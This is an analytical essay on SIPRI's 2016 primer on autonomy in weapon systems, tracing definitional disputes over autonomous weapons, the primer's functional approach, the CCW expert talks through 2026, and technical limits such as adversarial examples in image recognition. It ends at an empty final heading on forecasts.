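# SIPRI's 2016 primer on autonomy in weapon systems

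## The 2016 dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon

Vincent Boulanin's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2016), subtitled *A Primer on Autonomy*, is a working paper about weapons that carry out some of their tasks without a person directing them. These tasks include steering and, in some weapons, finding and attacking targets. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent body that studies armed conflict and arms control, published the primer in December 2016 as the first of a planned series. The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded the project. Boulanin, who now directs SIPRI's programme on the governance of AI, drew on existing literature and background interviews with experts. He wrote mainly for diplomats, who had been discussing autonomous weapons under a United Nations treaty for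 three years without agreeing on what counted as one.

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that may be excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its member states took up "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, in 2013, and held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Negotiations had not begun, and delegates argued about whether to take formal action although the question was not on the official agenda. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, was pressing for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using such weapons. Boulanin counted nine clear supporters of a ban (Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Pakistan, Palestine and Zimbabwe) and three more states open to one (Croatia, Ireland and Sri Lanka). Most states said they weren't ready to discuss a ban.

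### What hung on the definition

At the three meetings, some states defined autonomy so broadly that it covered weapons already in service, while others defined it so narrowly that it covered only machines nobody had built. Delegates could therefore agree on whether lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) were a cause for concern while thinking of different weapons.

Boulanin lists seven types of weapon in service that select and engage targets without direct human involvement. Missile and rocket defences, such as the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and Israel's Iron Dome, use radar to detect an incoming projectile and a computer to aim and fire at it. Armed forces have used such defences since the 1980s, in at least 30 countries. Israel's Trophy protects armoured vehicles in a similar way. The British Brimstone missile and the Franco-Swedish Bonus artillery shell carry sensors and software that compare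 what they detect with stored target signatures. The American CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule, waits underwater for the sound of a submarine. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, which circles over a chosen area for a set time and looks for a target to strike.

Under a wide definition, a ban on autonomous weapons would have covered some or all of these weapons unless the drafters wrote in exceptions. Under a narrow one, no state would have had to give up any weapon it already had, and the ban could accurately have been called "pre-emptive". SIPRI's *Mapping the Innovation Ecosystem Driving the Advance of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2016), a companion to the primer, reports that several delegations had also raised concerns about how a new protocol on LAWS might affect innovation. Austin Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, calls the lack of a definition one of the major stumbling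 blocks to an effective international response, whether regulation or a ban on development.

The United States owns many of the weapons in question, yet its definition is one of the wide ones, so a wish to protect advanced weapons can't explain every state's definition. However, the United States wrote its definition for an internal policy directive, under which calling a weapon autonomous leads to an extra review by senior officials. In a treaty that banned autonomous weapons, the same definition would have prohibited those weapons.

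### The plain definition

Boulanin starts by defining autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with the environment. An autonomous system is any hardware or software that can perform a task on its own after someone switches it on. By this standard, robot vacuum cleaners and many other systems are autonomous.

The primer credits this definition to Andrew Williams, an analyst at a NATO headquarters in Virginia, who wrote a chapter on defining autonomy for *Autonomous Systems*, a 2015 NATO volume he edited with Paul Scharre. Scharre gives a very similar definition in the opening chapter: "the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input". Boulanin's following sentence, about autonomous systems, is also close to Scharre's wording.

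Scharre observes that people who say "autonomous robot" may mean a Roomba or a Terminator, and that attempts to rank machines by "levels of autonomy" rarely agree with one another. He attributes this to people using "autonomy" in three senses: the relationship of command and control between human and machine, the sophistication of the machine's decisions, and the type of decision being automated. Scharre treats these as independent dimensions, so a machine can score high on one and low on another. The CAPTOR, for example, can fire with no human nearby, but its decision amounts to recognising a sound.

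Boulanin takes over this three-way division and, in an appendix, sorts the definitions then in circulation by it.

### How far a human is involved

The most familiar way to classify autonomous machines is by the human's role. If a machine needs human input at some stage to complete its task, there is a human *in the loop*, and the machine is semi-autonomous. The South Korean SGR-A1 sentry gun, for example, reportedly detects intruders but waits for a soldier's permission to fire. If the machine can run by itself while a person watches and can step in when something goes wrong, the human is *on the loop*. If nobody can intervene, the human is *out of the loop*, and the machine is fully autonomous.

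Boulanin places the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch in this group, although they agreed on little else. In a directive of November 2012, the Department defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign for a ban, used the three-loop scheme in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* and described out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force without any human input.

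This approach directly addresses what most people object to. Heather Roff, a researcher who worked on the idea of "meaningful human control" over weapons, told the Future of Life Institute in November 2016 that "You can't offload your moral obligation to a non-moral agent." In Roff's view, a commander must take precautions and judge proportionality in each attack, and a weapon cannot fulfil that duty on the commander's behalf. If that's right, what matters is whether a person was there to decide, however sophisticated the software is. Another advantage is that nobody has to revise the test when the software improves.

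Defining autonomous weapons by the absence of human intervention raises two problems. Some machines shift between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous operation during a mission, depending on the surroundings and on what law and policy allow, so the label may suit a mode of use better than the weapon itself. "Intervention" can also be read broadly. Someone chose the Harpy's search area and loaded the signatures it looks for, and one could call that human control. The American definition addresses this by counting only intervention after activation.

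On that reading, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon. Boulanin writes more cautiously that, from the standpoint of command and control, all seven types "are, or could be labelled" semi-autonomous, since some of them operate with human involvement or under direct supervision. That label suits the sentry gun, but it is hard to reconcile with the title of Boulanin's own table, which describes the weapons as selecting and engaging targets "without direct human involvement".

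### How sophisticated the machine's decisions are

Engineers often use "autonomy" to mean how well a machine governs its own behaviour when its surroundings are uncertain. They commonly use a scale with three steps. An *automatic* machine, such as a robotic arm in a factory, responds mechanically to its sensors, follows a fixed procedure and can't cope with surprises. An *automated* machine handles some variation but follows preset rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An *autonomous* machine works out for itself what to do.

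The British Ministry of Defence had a very demanding standard for calling a system autonomous. In its 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, it reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which can perceive their surroundings, choose among several courses of action and bring about a desired state. The machine must not depend on human oversight, though oversight "may still be present". Classifications under this standard can therefore conflict with those of the loop scheme. A closely supervised machine could be autonomous by the British standard, while an unsupervised Harpy would probably count only as automated, because it compares signals with a stored list. Canada also judged autonomy by a machine's capabilities but set no threshold. In a discussion paper for the 2016 meeting, it called autonomy "a subjective assessment of a robot's capabilities",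 relative to the mission, the environment and the mechanical system.

A serious argument supports defining autonomous weapons by their sophistication. If a weapon follows known rules, a commander can foresee what it will do and take responsibility for it, much as with a conventional missile. Machines whose individual actions nobody can predict create a new difficulty. A definition that covers only those machines keeps the debate on that difficulty and excludes defensive systems that navies have used for decades.

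Boulanin objects on practical grounds. The three labels may be useful as concepts, but it has proved hard to measure where a given system falls, and experts disagree about the boundaries both within and between disciplines. Some regard an autonomous system as just a more complex automated one. Measurement may be possible in principle. The primer quotes the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, who wrote in 2004 that researchers often gauge autonomy by comparing how much the environment can vary with the mean time between failures. But Boulanin's objection seems right for diplomacy, since governments seem unlikely to share such data about their missiles.

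The evidence that experts shared the British conception is also weaker than it looks, because a reader of the primer could easily count one source as two. To show how some experts separate autonomous from automated systems, Boulanin quotes a long definition and credits it to Williams, but it is almost word for word the British ministry's. The ministry has "is able to take appropriate action" where the version credited to Williams has "can take", and the rest of the shared text is identical apart from a hyphen. The footnote cites a different book, David Mindell's *Our Robots, Ourselves*. Williams was most likely repeating the ministry's words, since the British note came out four years before Williams's chapter and the quotation ends with a remark about "an autonomous unmanned aircraft", as one would expect in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft.

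### Which tasks the machine takes over

SIPRI preferred the remaining approach, which defines autonomous weapons by the tasks they perform by themselves. A weapon that chooses its own targets raises far more legal and ethical problems than one that only navigates by itself, so a definition can name the tasks that matter and ignore the others.

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon by what it calls critical functions, as any weapon that can both select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting means searching for or detecting, identifying and tracking targets, and attacking includes intercepting, neutralising, damaging and destroying them. Switzerland proposed a broader definition in a working paper of March 2016. It covers weapons that can carry out tasks governed by international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, "in partial or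 full replacement of a human in the use of force". The word "partial" means that the definition includes weapons that leave some of the job to a person, and the Swiss added that the tasks need not be confined to targeting.

A definition based on choosing and attacking targets helps government lawyers identify what to examine, because the law of armed conflict already governs how people perform those tasks. But the Red Cross's definition is also broad. It includes the Harpy, which searches for, identifies and attacks targets, and Iron Dome is at least a candidate.

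The Red Cross and American definitions are sorted into different families, but their wording is similar enough to blur the distinction. Both refer to selecting and attacking (or "engaging") targets, and both depend on the absence of human intervention. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, in fact describes the American definition as "functional, not physical". Boulanin concedes that the sorting is "barely an ideal type" and gives the Holy See as an example that doesn't fit. The Holy See combined elements of the loop scheme and the engineers' approach, characterising armed robots by the degree and duration of supervision, the predictability of their behaviour, and the environment in which they operate.

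### The American and British wordings since 2016

On 25 January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the directive that Boulanin quotes, but the definition barely changed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the new text, which replaces "a human operator" with "an operator". The new definition expressly includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning a supervising operator who can override the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new directive preserved the 2012 definition.

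On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. Writing on 23 September in *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still described reviews under the directive as current practice and listed revising its requirements among the remedies under debate, so the 2023 wording was apparently still in force after the deadline.

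The British definition had begun to loosen by 2018. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, reported in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that ministers were still "excessively dismissive" of parliamentarians' concerns. But it also found signs in a new Ministry of Defence paper on human-machine teaming that the government was willing to discuss how to balance human and machine functions within a weapon. British statements from the same period put the necessary form of human control at the centre of the debate, which is much closer to the loop scheme than to "higher level intent". Because Article 36's account ends in 2018, it can't show whether the 2011 wording has any force in 2026.

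No international definition has replaced either one. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reported in March that international forums still had no agreed definition of LAWS, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* made the same point about "autonomous weapons" in July. Even a single document can use more than one meaning. The CSIS brief describes a weapon that is given a goal and chooses its own route, target and method of attack, which is close to the British idea of 2011. It states that no one has fielded that kind of autonomy from end to end, but a few pages later it states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

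## SIPRI's answer: judge each function, not the whole weapon

Boulanin recommends asking which tasks a weapon carries out without a person instead of whether the whole weapon is autonomous. The primer calls this the *functional approach*.

Boulanin calls it "imprecise, if not meaningless" to treat autonomy as a general attribute of a system, because a modern weapon performs many tasks and a single label ignores the differences between them. An armed drone might navigate with almost no human control, even flying home when it loses its radio link, but be unable to fire until an operator agrees. Tasks also require different degrees of self-government from the software, with more needed to find a way around unexpected obstacles than to release a bomb at set coordinates. Both the human control and the software's self-government can change during a flight, because an operator's power to direct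 or cancel a task may depend on the surroundings, the complexity of the mission and the rules in force.

The tasks also differ in how much they matter. Someone who knows only that a drone is "autonomous" can't tell whether it just lands by itself or picks its own targets.

This approach still uses the criteria from the rival definitions, namely how far a person is involved and how sophisticated the machine's decisions are, but it applies them to each function separately. The answers for one function don't determine the answers for the rest of the weapon.

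### Five areas of tasks

Boulanin sorts the functions of military machines into five areas:

- *Mobility* covers navigation, take-off and landing, avoiding collisions, and returning to base after losing contact.
- *Health management* means looking after the machine's own working order. A machine might notice that its power is low and recharge, or detect a fault and repair it.
- *Interoperability* is work with other machines or with people. In a swarm, many cheap robots carry out a task in concert. Voice command also belongs here, and in 2016 some military platforms already had it, though only for non-critical tasks.
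- *Battlefield intelligence* means finding and analysing data that operators or commanders can use.
- *Use of force* covers searching for, identifying, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

Boulanin reports that by 2016 delegates and experts increasingly agreed that the real concern lay in the last two areas, which some called the "critical functions". The Red Cross uses that term only for selecting and attacking targets, as in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the report of an expert meeting it held in March 2016. A reconnaissance drone that sorts its own footage and sends headquarters a summary of troop movements would therefore have an autonomous critical function in the primer's sense but probably not in the Red Cross's.

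Two of the primer's closing recommendations to diplomats follow from this scheme. The first is to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" and drop LAWS as a general category. Boulanin argues that talking about LAWS keeps states arguing over the level at which a system becomes autonomous, when their actual worries are about particular tasks.

Boulanin's second piece of advice is that states should not look at targeting alone. Navigation, swarming and self-repair can determine how dangerous a weapon is in attack, and it's unclear what human control of a large swarm would mean. Technology developed for one function can also be used for another. The image-processing software that lets a machine steer by camera may closely resemble the software that recognises targets. This advice is in slight tension with the claim that autonomous navigation is mostly harmless. But Boulanin asks states only to keep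 such functions under scrutiny, which seems about right, since a treaty could hardly restrict steering software that civilian machines also need.

### The Harpy, task by task

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for enemy radars, is autonomous under the American and Red Cross definitions but not under the 2011 British standard.

Going through the five areas gives a description of the Harpy, not a verdict on it. The Harpy flies and circles by itself, within an area and a time that people set beforehand. Health management hardly matters in a weapon that flies once and destroys itself. On interoperability, Boulanin notes that some loitering munitions may be able to swarm, but doesn't say that the Harpy is one of them. The Harpy gathers data on radar signals for its own attack, not to inform a commander. In the use of force, people choose the class of target by loading the signatures,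 and the Harpy finds a particular radar of that class and strikes it.

A British and an American official could both accept that description but would still disagree about its last part. A human is in control if choosing the class of target counts as choosing the target, and the machine is merely automated if matching a signature doesn't count as making a decision.

Unlike the Harpy, the South Korean SGR-A1 sentry gun reportedly waits for a soldier's permission to fire, which leaves one task in the use of force to a person. A label for the whole weapon can easily hide this difference. Boulanin's table of weapons in service nevertheless puts the two under one heading, which is the kind of grouping the functional approach was supposed to replace.

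### Objections to the functional approach

A government cannot decide which weapons to forbid from a list of functions alone. Two states can agree on what the Harpy does and disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to use it. Boulanin could reply that the approach helps lawyers see what to examine and leaves the rule to them. The CCW's working group on the subject, the GGE on LAWS, later proceeded in roughly this way. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, describes the weapons first and sets out the prohibitions separately. But those prohibitions depend very little on functions. One of them forbids using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of armed conflict requires. The Red Cross (2026) also wants to ban systems designed or used to target humans directly and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. Whether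 a weapon breaks any of these rules depends on what it hits and how predictable it is. So the functional approach can settle which weapons a treaty covers, but the drafters need other grounds for deciding what to prohibit.

Another complaint is that the approach covers weapons that armies have used for decades. UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, goes back as far as landmines, which operate by themselves once armed. The obvious answer is that describing a weapon doesn't ban it. Old weapons are also the only ones with a record to learn from, and the Red Cross argued in 2016 that experience with them can show where the limits belong. That answer is less persuasive in a negotiation, because governments read a description with the eventual rules in mind. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States wrote that disagreement in the working group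 about the nature of the weapons had led to "divergent perspectives about future outcomes". To reassure such governments, the December 2025 draft leaves open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

The functional approach also leaves part of the old dispute unresolved, because people still have to decide when the *selection* of a target is autonomous. The Harpy shows that this is not obvious. Sari (2026), a paper on target selection, quotes several definitions that all use the word "select", including the Pentagon's and one by the chair of the working group. Disagreement over that word is still a narrower problem than disagreement over whole weapons, and the working group made some progress on it in 2026.

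A more damaging objection concerns the decisions people make before launch. Suppose an air force launches two identical Harpies, one over a desert where officers have plotted every radar and the other over a port where they know little about who is transmitting. Both weapons perform the same functions in the same way, but people have largely chosen the target for the one over the desert. A defender of the functional approach can reply that planning limits each function, since the search area limits mobility and the list of signatures limits the use of force. That reply accounts for whatever the planners load into the weapon, but not for what they know about the place. The GGE on LAWS handled the problem with separate provisions, under which states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

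Some critics reject the word "autonomous" for any machine. Boulanin cites a 2014 article by Stensson and Jansson, who argue that the concept implies qualities technologies cannot have. They are right about a Harpy if autonomy means having a will or moral responsibility. But the primer's definition requires only that a machine can carry out a task without human input. Replacing "autonomous" with "without human input" throughout would not change any of the questions about targeting.

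The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reached a similar view in 2012 for different reasons. It considered defining levels of autonomy a waste of time and money because people supervise every system to some degree. It added that weapons are no more fully autonomous than sailors or marines are. Its objection to levels supports Boulanin's case against labelling whole weapons, but its point about supervision is too general to be useful. A commander who launches a Harpy supervises it "to some degree" and still doesn't approve the radar it hits.

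### What the Geneva talks made of it

The treaty's members agreed in 2016 to replace their informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. It works by consensus, so a single state can block any sentence. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the American delegation, counts eleven guiding principles and six annual reports over the following decade, none of them legally binding. The group first had one-year mandates and lost much of its progress each time. For 2024 to 2026 it received a three-year mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result might or might not become a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept the draft in a single "rolling text".

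The group's description of the weapons changed several times. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the provisional wording in November 2024 covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. By December 2025, a system had to be able to do all three. Just Security reports that when the last session opened on 31 August 2026, the text described weapons and connected technology able to "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operating the system". A distant computer connected to the weapon could therefore be part of the system.

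The Red Cross (2026) warned the delegates not to weaken this paragraph or reduce its scope, and they argued over it until the final day. On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report, the chair put an interpretation on record, according to a United Nations transcript. Under this interpretation, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and it makes no difference what a weapon mainly does or what it was designed to do. The group had considered proposals to use those tests but had not adopted them.

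The chair also addressed who selects a target. People may themselves choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. That differs from giving the weapon a category of targets and letting it determine which objects in the category to attack. A weapon used in this second way still fits the description of a LAWS. By this reading the Harpy is a LAWS, because its operators supply only the category.

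The description is functional in that it names only three tasks. Other provisions of the GGE on LAWS draft also focus on these tasks. They would have a human assess the legal effects of "the identification, selection and engagement functions" and would have states review any modification that significantly affects those functions. Yet the capability test also departs from the primer. If a sentry gun has a mode in which it can find and shoot people by itself, it appears to count as a LAWS even while a soldier approves every shot. Boulanin wanted to follow how control changes with the function and the moment, whereas the GGE looks at what the weapon can do in its most autonomous mode. The GGE's test has a practical advantage, because an army can switch modes in a second without outsiders knowing.

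States followed little of the advice to look beyond targeting. The United Nations transcript shows that, before the adoption, Türkiye even said it understood that one of the rules did not prohibit autonomous self-protection and navigation within mission parameters that a person had authorised.

None of this proves that the primer influenced anyone. The group's three verbs are closer to the American and Red Cross definitions, which both predate the primer, than to anything distinctive in Boulanin's scheme. Boulanin credits the idea that autonomy belongs to functions to a 2014 paper by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and notes that UNIDIR's Kerstin Vignard had argued the same point to the delegates in April 2016. Switzerland, one of SIPRI's funders, had proposed its own task-based definition that March. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental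 Experts* lists two papers by the chair on the "critical functions of LAWS", but the phrase was in use before SIPRI adopted it. SIPRI did have access to the delegates. For example, UNODA lists a SIPRI briefing on the procurement of military AI during the March 2026 session. But the rolling text has no citations, and SIPRI's access is weak evidence of influence because so many others were making the same argument.

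### The name "LAWS" and the search for a treaty

The primer clearly did not change the terminology. The group kept the name LAWS, although its December 2025 draft specifies that a weapon still counts if someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects. Stop Killer Robots wants the word "lethal" removed because it considers lethality an effect, not a characteristic of a weapon. Even SIPRI, in reviewing the events of 2025, wrote of "autonomous weapon systems" and described them as whole weapons that can identify, select and engage targets.

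The description is also not quite a definition. The chair had called the paragraph "a working characterization", though Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons.

Human control was harder to settle. According to Just Security, most states wanted a requirement of "meaningful human control" at all times. The United States and others objected that the phrase meant different things to different states, so the text at the start of the last session called for "human judgment and control" and added that this did not imply constant direct control. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair explains that another paragraph was removed because some delegations would not accept "shall",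 which sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

The group adopted its report by consensus the next night. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, shows how differently states understood the report. Austria called the outcome "quite below our expectations" and wanted to use it as the basis for starting negotiations on a protocol. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for any new restriction.

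The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Løvold (2026), who wanted a treaty, gives a detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status unsettled. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

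Boulanin had hoped that a focus on functions would give the talks "a much more consensual and constructive basis". The states did reach consensus on a largely functional description, but Russia objected to new restrictions as such, however the weapons were described. According to Just Security, a majority of the CCW's parties, numbering at least 18, can require a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and such a majority probably existed before the Review Conference began. But by Løvold's account, either Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules within the CCW. Supporters of a treaty would have to negotiate elsewhere to avoid that veto, and Just Security mentions the UN General Assembly and a separate process led by states as possible places.

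## How the primer explains the workings and limits of autonomy

According to Boulanin, every autonomous machine senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, whatever its task and however closely people supervise it. Robot vacuum cleaners follow this cycle, and so do the weapons under discussion in Geneva.

### Sense, decide and act

A machine needs sensors to collect data and software to interpret them. To find a target, the software typically compares patterns in the data with patterns in its memory, as the Harpy does with radar signals. Engineers call this *automatic target recognition* (ATR). A computer finds patterns mathematically rather than as a person would, so it can make mistakes that no person would make.

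The control system then decides what to do. Boulanin describes two kinds, adapting a classification from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence.

*Reflex-based* control systems follow fixed if-then rules. A landmine has one rule: if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms, detonate. Such a rule works only where the sensors pick up everything that matters, and a landmine's sensor can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer of the same weight. Some reflex-based systems also have a *model of the world*, which keeps track of things the sensors can't currently detect. A vacuum cleaner's model could be just a map of the floor. Even with the map, the vacuum cleaner goes straight from situation to action by fixed rules.

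*Optimization-based* control systems compare possible actions by their likely consequences. They use a model of the world, a *value function* that scores outcomes, and rules for searching for a plan. Boulanin's example is the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile for attacking aircraft beyond the pilot's sight. People choose the target beforehand. The missile's control system works out the quickest and most energy-efficient route to the target, then tracks the target until it has an opportunity to attack.

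Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen give an example of a value function in a footnote to SIPRI's longer report of November 2017. If the task is to pick up an object, the function might assign 1 to picking it up, 0 to failing, and 0.5 to picking it up and then dropping it. Suppose a robot has a quick grip that holds the object 70% of the time and otherwise drops it, and a careful grip that holds it 80% of the time and otherwise never lifts it. On average the quick grip scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the careful grip scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the robot uses the quick grip. If the programmer changes the score for a drop to 0, the quick grip's average falls to 0.7 and the robot switches to the careful one, although the programmer never wrote a rule about grips.

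This makes optimization-based systems more flexible, since they can handle situations their designers didn't foresee. Boulanin adds that their behaviour can still be predictable.

Either kind of control system can include a *randomized algorithm*, which makes some choices at random. A vacuum cleaner that keeps bumping into the same chair can get free by randomly turning left or right, and a planner can use chance to avoid checking every combination of actions. However, the machine may then behave differently when it meets the same situation again, so testers can't conclude from one good result that it will behave well the next time. Designers therefore rarely use such algorithms where a failure could kill someone.

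Finally, the machine acts through motors and other actuators, which drive its wheels, wings or weapons. Sensors may feed the result back to the control system. One machine can contain all these parts, or a network of machines can share them. Boulanin agrees with the Pentagon's Defense Science Board that the software matters most, which makes progress in autonomy hard for outsiders to track.

### What makes a task hard to automate

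A landmine shows that autonomy as such is easy to achieve. How hard it is in a given case depends on the task and the environment, and human intuition is a poor guide to either. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers can play checkers like an adult but struggle to match a one-year-old's perception and mobility. What counts is how easily a programmer can express the task in mathematics. Boulanin lists four features that affect this:

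- *Precision* is how well people can define the task, and whether it follows clear rules.
- *Tangibility* is whether they can measure the outcome.
- *Dimensionality* is how many decisions the machine must make in sequence, and how many options it has each time.
- *Interaction* is whether it has to deal with other machines or with people, whose behaviour is often unpredictable.

An environment is easier for a machine to operate in if sensors can observe all of it, if engineers understand it well, and if it is orderly, uncluttered and unchanging. It is harder if the same action can have different effects, or if an opponent is trying to defeat the machine.

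These features explain why flying is easier to automate than driving. The air contains few obstacles, and its physics is well understood. By 2016 a drone could take off, follow satellite-navigation points and land by itself, although flying low among unfamiliar obstacles and coping with jamming were still challenges. On land, the terrain varies and vehicles have to deal with people. Engineers could make vehicles drive themselves in a factory or on a motorway, because they could map or model such places in advance. In a city centre, Boulanin thought it "difficult—if not impossible" for a programmer to model every combination of events. There would always be a risk of a *corner case*, a situation that the model leaves out.

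A much harder task is applying the law of armed conflict's rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody has defined "excessive" precisely. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so people can disagree even afterwards about whether an attack was justified. The advantage also depends on later events in the campaign and on how the enemy responds. To put all this into a value function, a programmer would have to decide how many civilian deaths a destroyed radar is worth. Boulanin considers it debatable whether such principles "could, or should, ever be represented" in terms a computer could reason with. The people using a Harpy have to judge proportionality before they launch it.

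### The state of the technology in 2016

Boulanin concluded that poor perception was holding back four of the five areas of military tasks, all except health management. Target recognition had existed since the 1970s, according to the 2017 report, but it worked only on large, well-defined objects, such as tanks and enemy radars, in good weather and uncluttered surroundings. Drones that steered by camera detected shapes but couldn't tell a door from a wall. People drove nearly all military ground robots by remote control. Surveillance drones couldn't analyse their footage on board.

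Civilian image recognition was much more advanced, and some systems outperformed people at recognising faces. But they did best on images and video from the internet, while a robot has to perceive continuously. Computer vision could also recognise that someone was running but not determine why. This is a serious limitation in a weapon, because a fighter and a civilian may differ only in what they are doing. Speech software, similarly, was getting better at recognising words but had trouble following what people were talking about.

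### Two experiments on fooling image recognition

Boulanin cites two experiments to show how strange a computer's errors can be. Both tested neural networks, which are programs that learn to classify images from examples.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image. Let *x* be the image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, *f* the network, and *l* a wrong label. They wanted the smallest change *r* for which *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel staying between 0 and 1. This was too hard to compute exactly, so they instead minimised *c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*), where the loss is lower the closer the network comes to giving the wrong label, and *c* sets how heavily the size of the change counts.

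They succeeded with every image they tried, on every network they studied, using changes that were hard to see. With handwritten digits, targeted changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

The altered images also fooled other networks, to some extent. In one test, the researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data and altered images to fool one of them. The other network misclassified 5.9% of these images, and this rose to 43% when the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1. Random noise of that size caused an error rate of only 2.7%. An enemy might therefore be able to fool a weapon without having a copy of its software.

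Boulanin illustrates this work with a lion that the software mislabels as a library. That example probably comes from the other paper he cites, whose abstract uses it to describe the earlier experiment by Szegedy and colleagues. In the altered photographs printed in their own paper, the network labels every object an ostrich.

The other paper reverses the procedure. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random images. Their program repeatedly made random changes to an image and kept the result if a network became more confident that it showed, say, a starfish. In fewer than 50 rounds, the program produced unrecognisable images that a network for handwritten digits labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on photographs was harder to fool. Its median confidence across 1,000 categories was only about 22% after 20,000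 rounds when the program altered individual pixels, but reached 88% after 5,000 rounds when the program evolved regular patterns instead.

The researchers suggest that such a network divides all possible images among its categories, including images unlike any it was trained on. It can therefore label an image "starfish" with high confidence even when the image doesn't resemble one. If that's right, a high confidence score isn't a reliable safeguard when a weapon encounters something unfamiliar.

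Boulanin reports that fooling images are "easy to produce" but doesn't mention that Nguyen and colleagues tried to defend against them by adding fooling images to the training data under a separate label. Fifteen rounds of this did not help the digit network, but a single round cut the photograph network's median confidence in new fooling images from 88% to 12%.

Both experiments altered image files directly. To fool a weapon, someone would have to change how a real vehicle looks to a moving camera, which is harder. But *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) still describes imperceptible changes as a significant risk when people use neural networks in the real world.

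### The primer's case on machine learning

In 2016 programmers still wrote most software by hand, defining both the problem and the way to solve it. With machine learning, they build a system that finds statistical relationships in data. The system may learn from examples labelled with the right answers or from rewards for good results. Boulanin expected machine learning to improve everything from navigation to target recognition, but saw two main dangers.

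The primer describes two dangers of machine learning. The first is that a deep neural network is a "black box". People can observe its inputs and outputs, but they have difficulty understanding what it has learned, and so how it will react to data very different from its training data. The second danger depends on when the system learns. Engineers can freeze a system after training it *offline*, but a system that learns *online* keeps changing after deployment and might learn something that nobody intended.

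Boulanin reported that machine learning in weapons had not gone beyond experimental research. He thought its use in deployed weapons was "unlikely in the near future" unless engineers solved some of the problems it posed for verification, the process of checking that a system meets its requirements. His fourth recommendation to diplomats was therefore to examine machine learning more closely, particularly how to regulate systems that learn offline and online.

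These warnings are hard to reconcile with the primer's earlier statement that control systems "do only what they are programmed to do", however complex the programming. That is true in that a computer has no free will and only executes its code. It is reassuring about a landmine, whose designer wrote the rule, and somewhat reassuring about the Meteor, whose designers chose the goal. But the programmer of a learning system writes the learning procedure, not the rules it produces, so the code can run exactly as written and still produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

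Freezing the system solves only part of this problem, because it stops the weapon from changing but doesn't reveal what the weapon has already learned. The networks in both image-fooling experiments had finished learning before the researchers tested them, and they still made absurd mistakes.

### The forecasts ten years on

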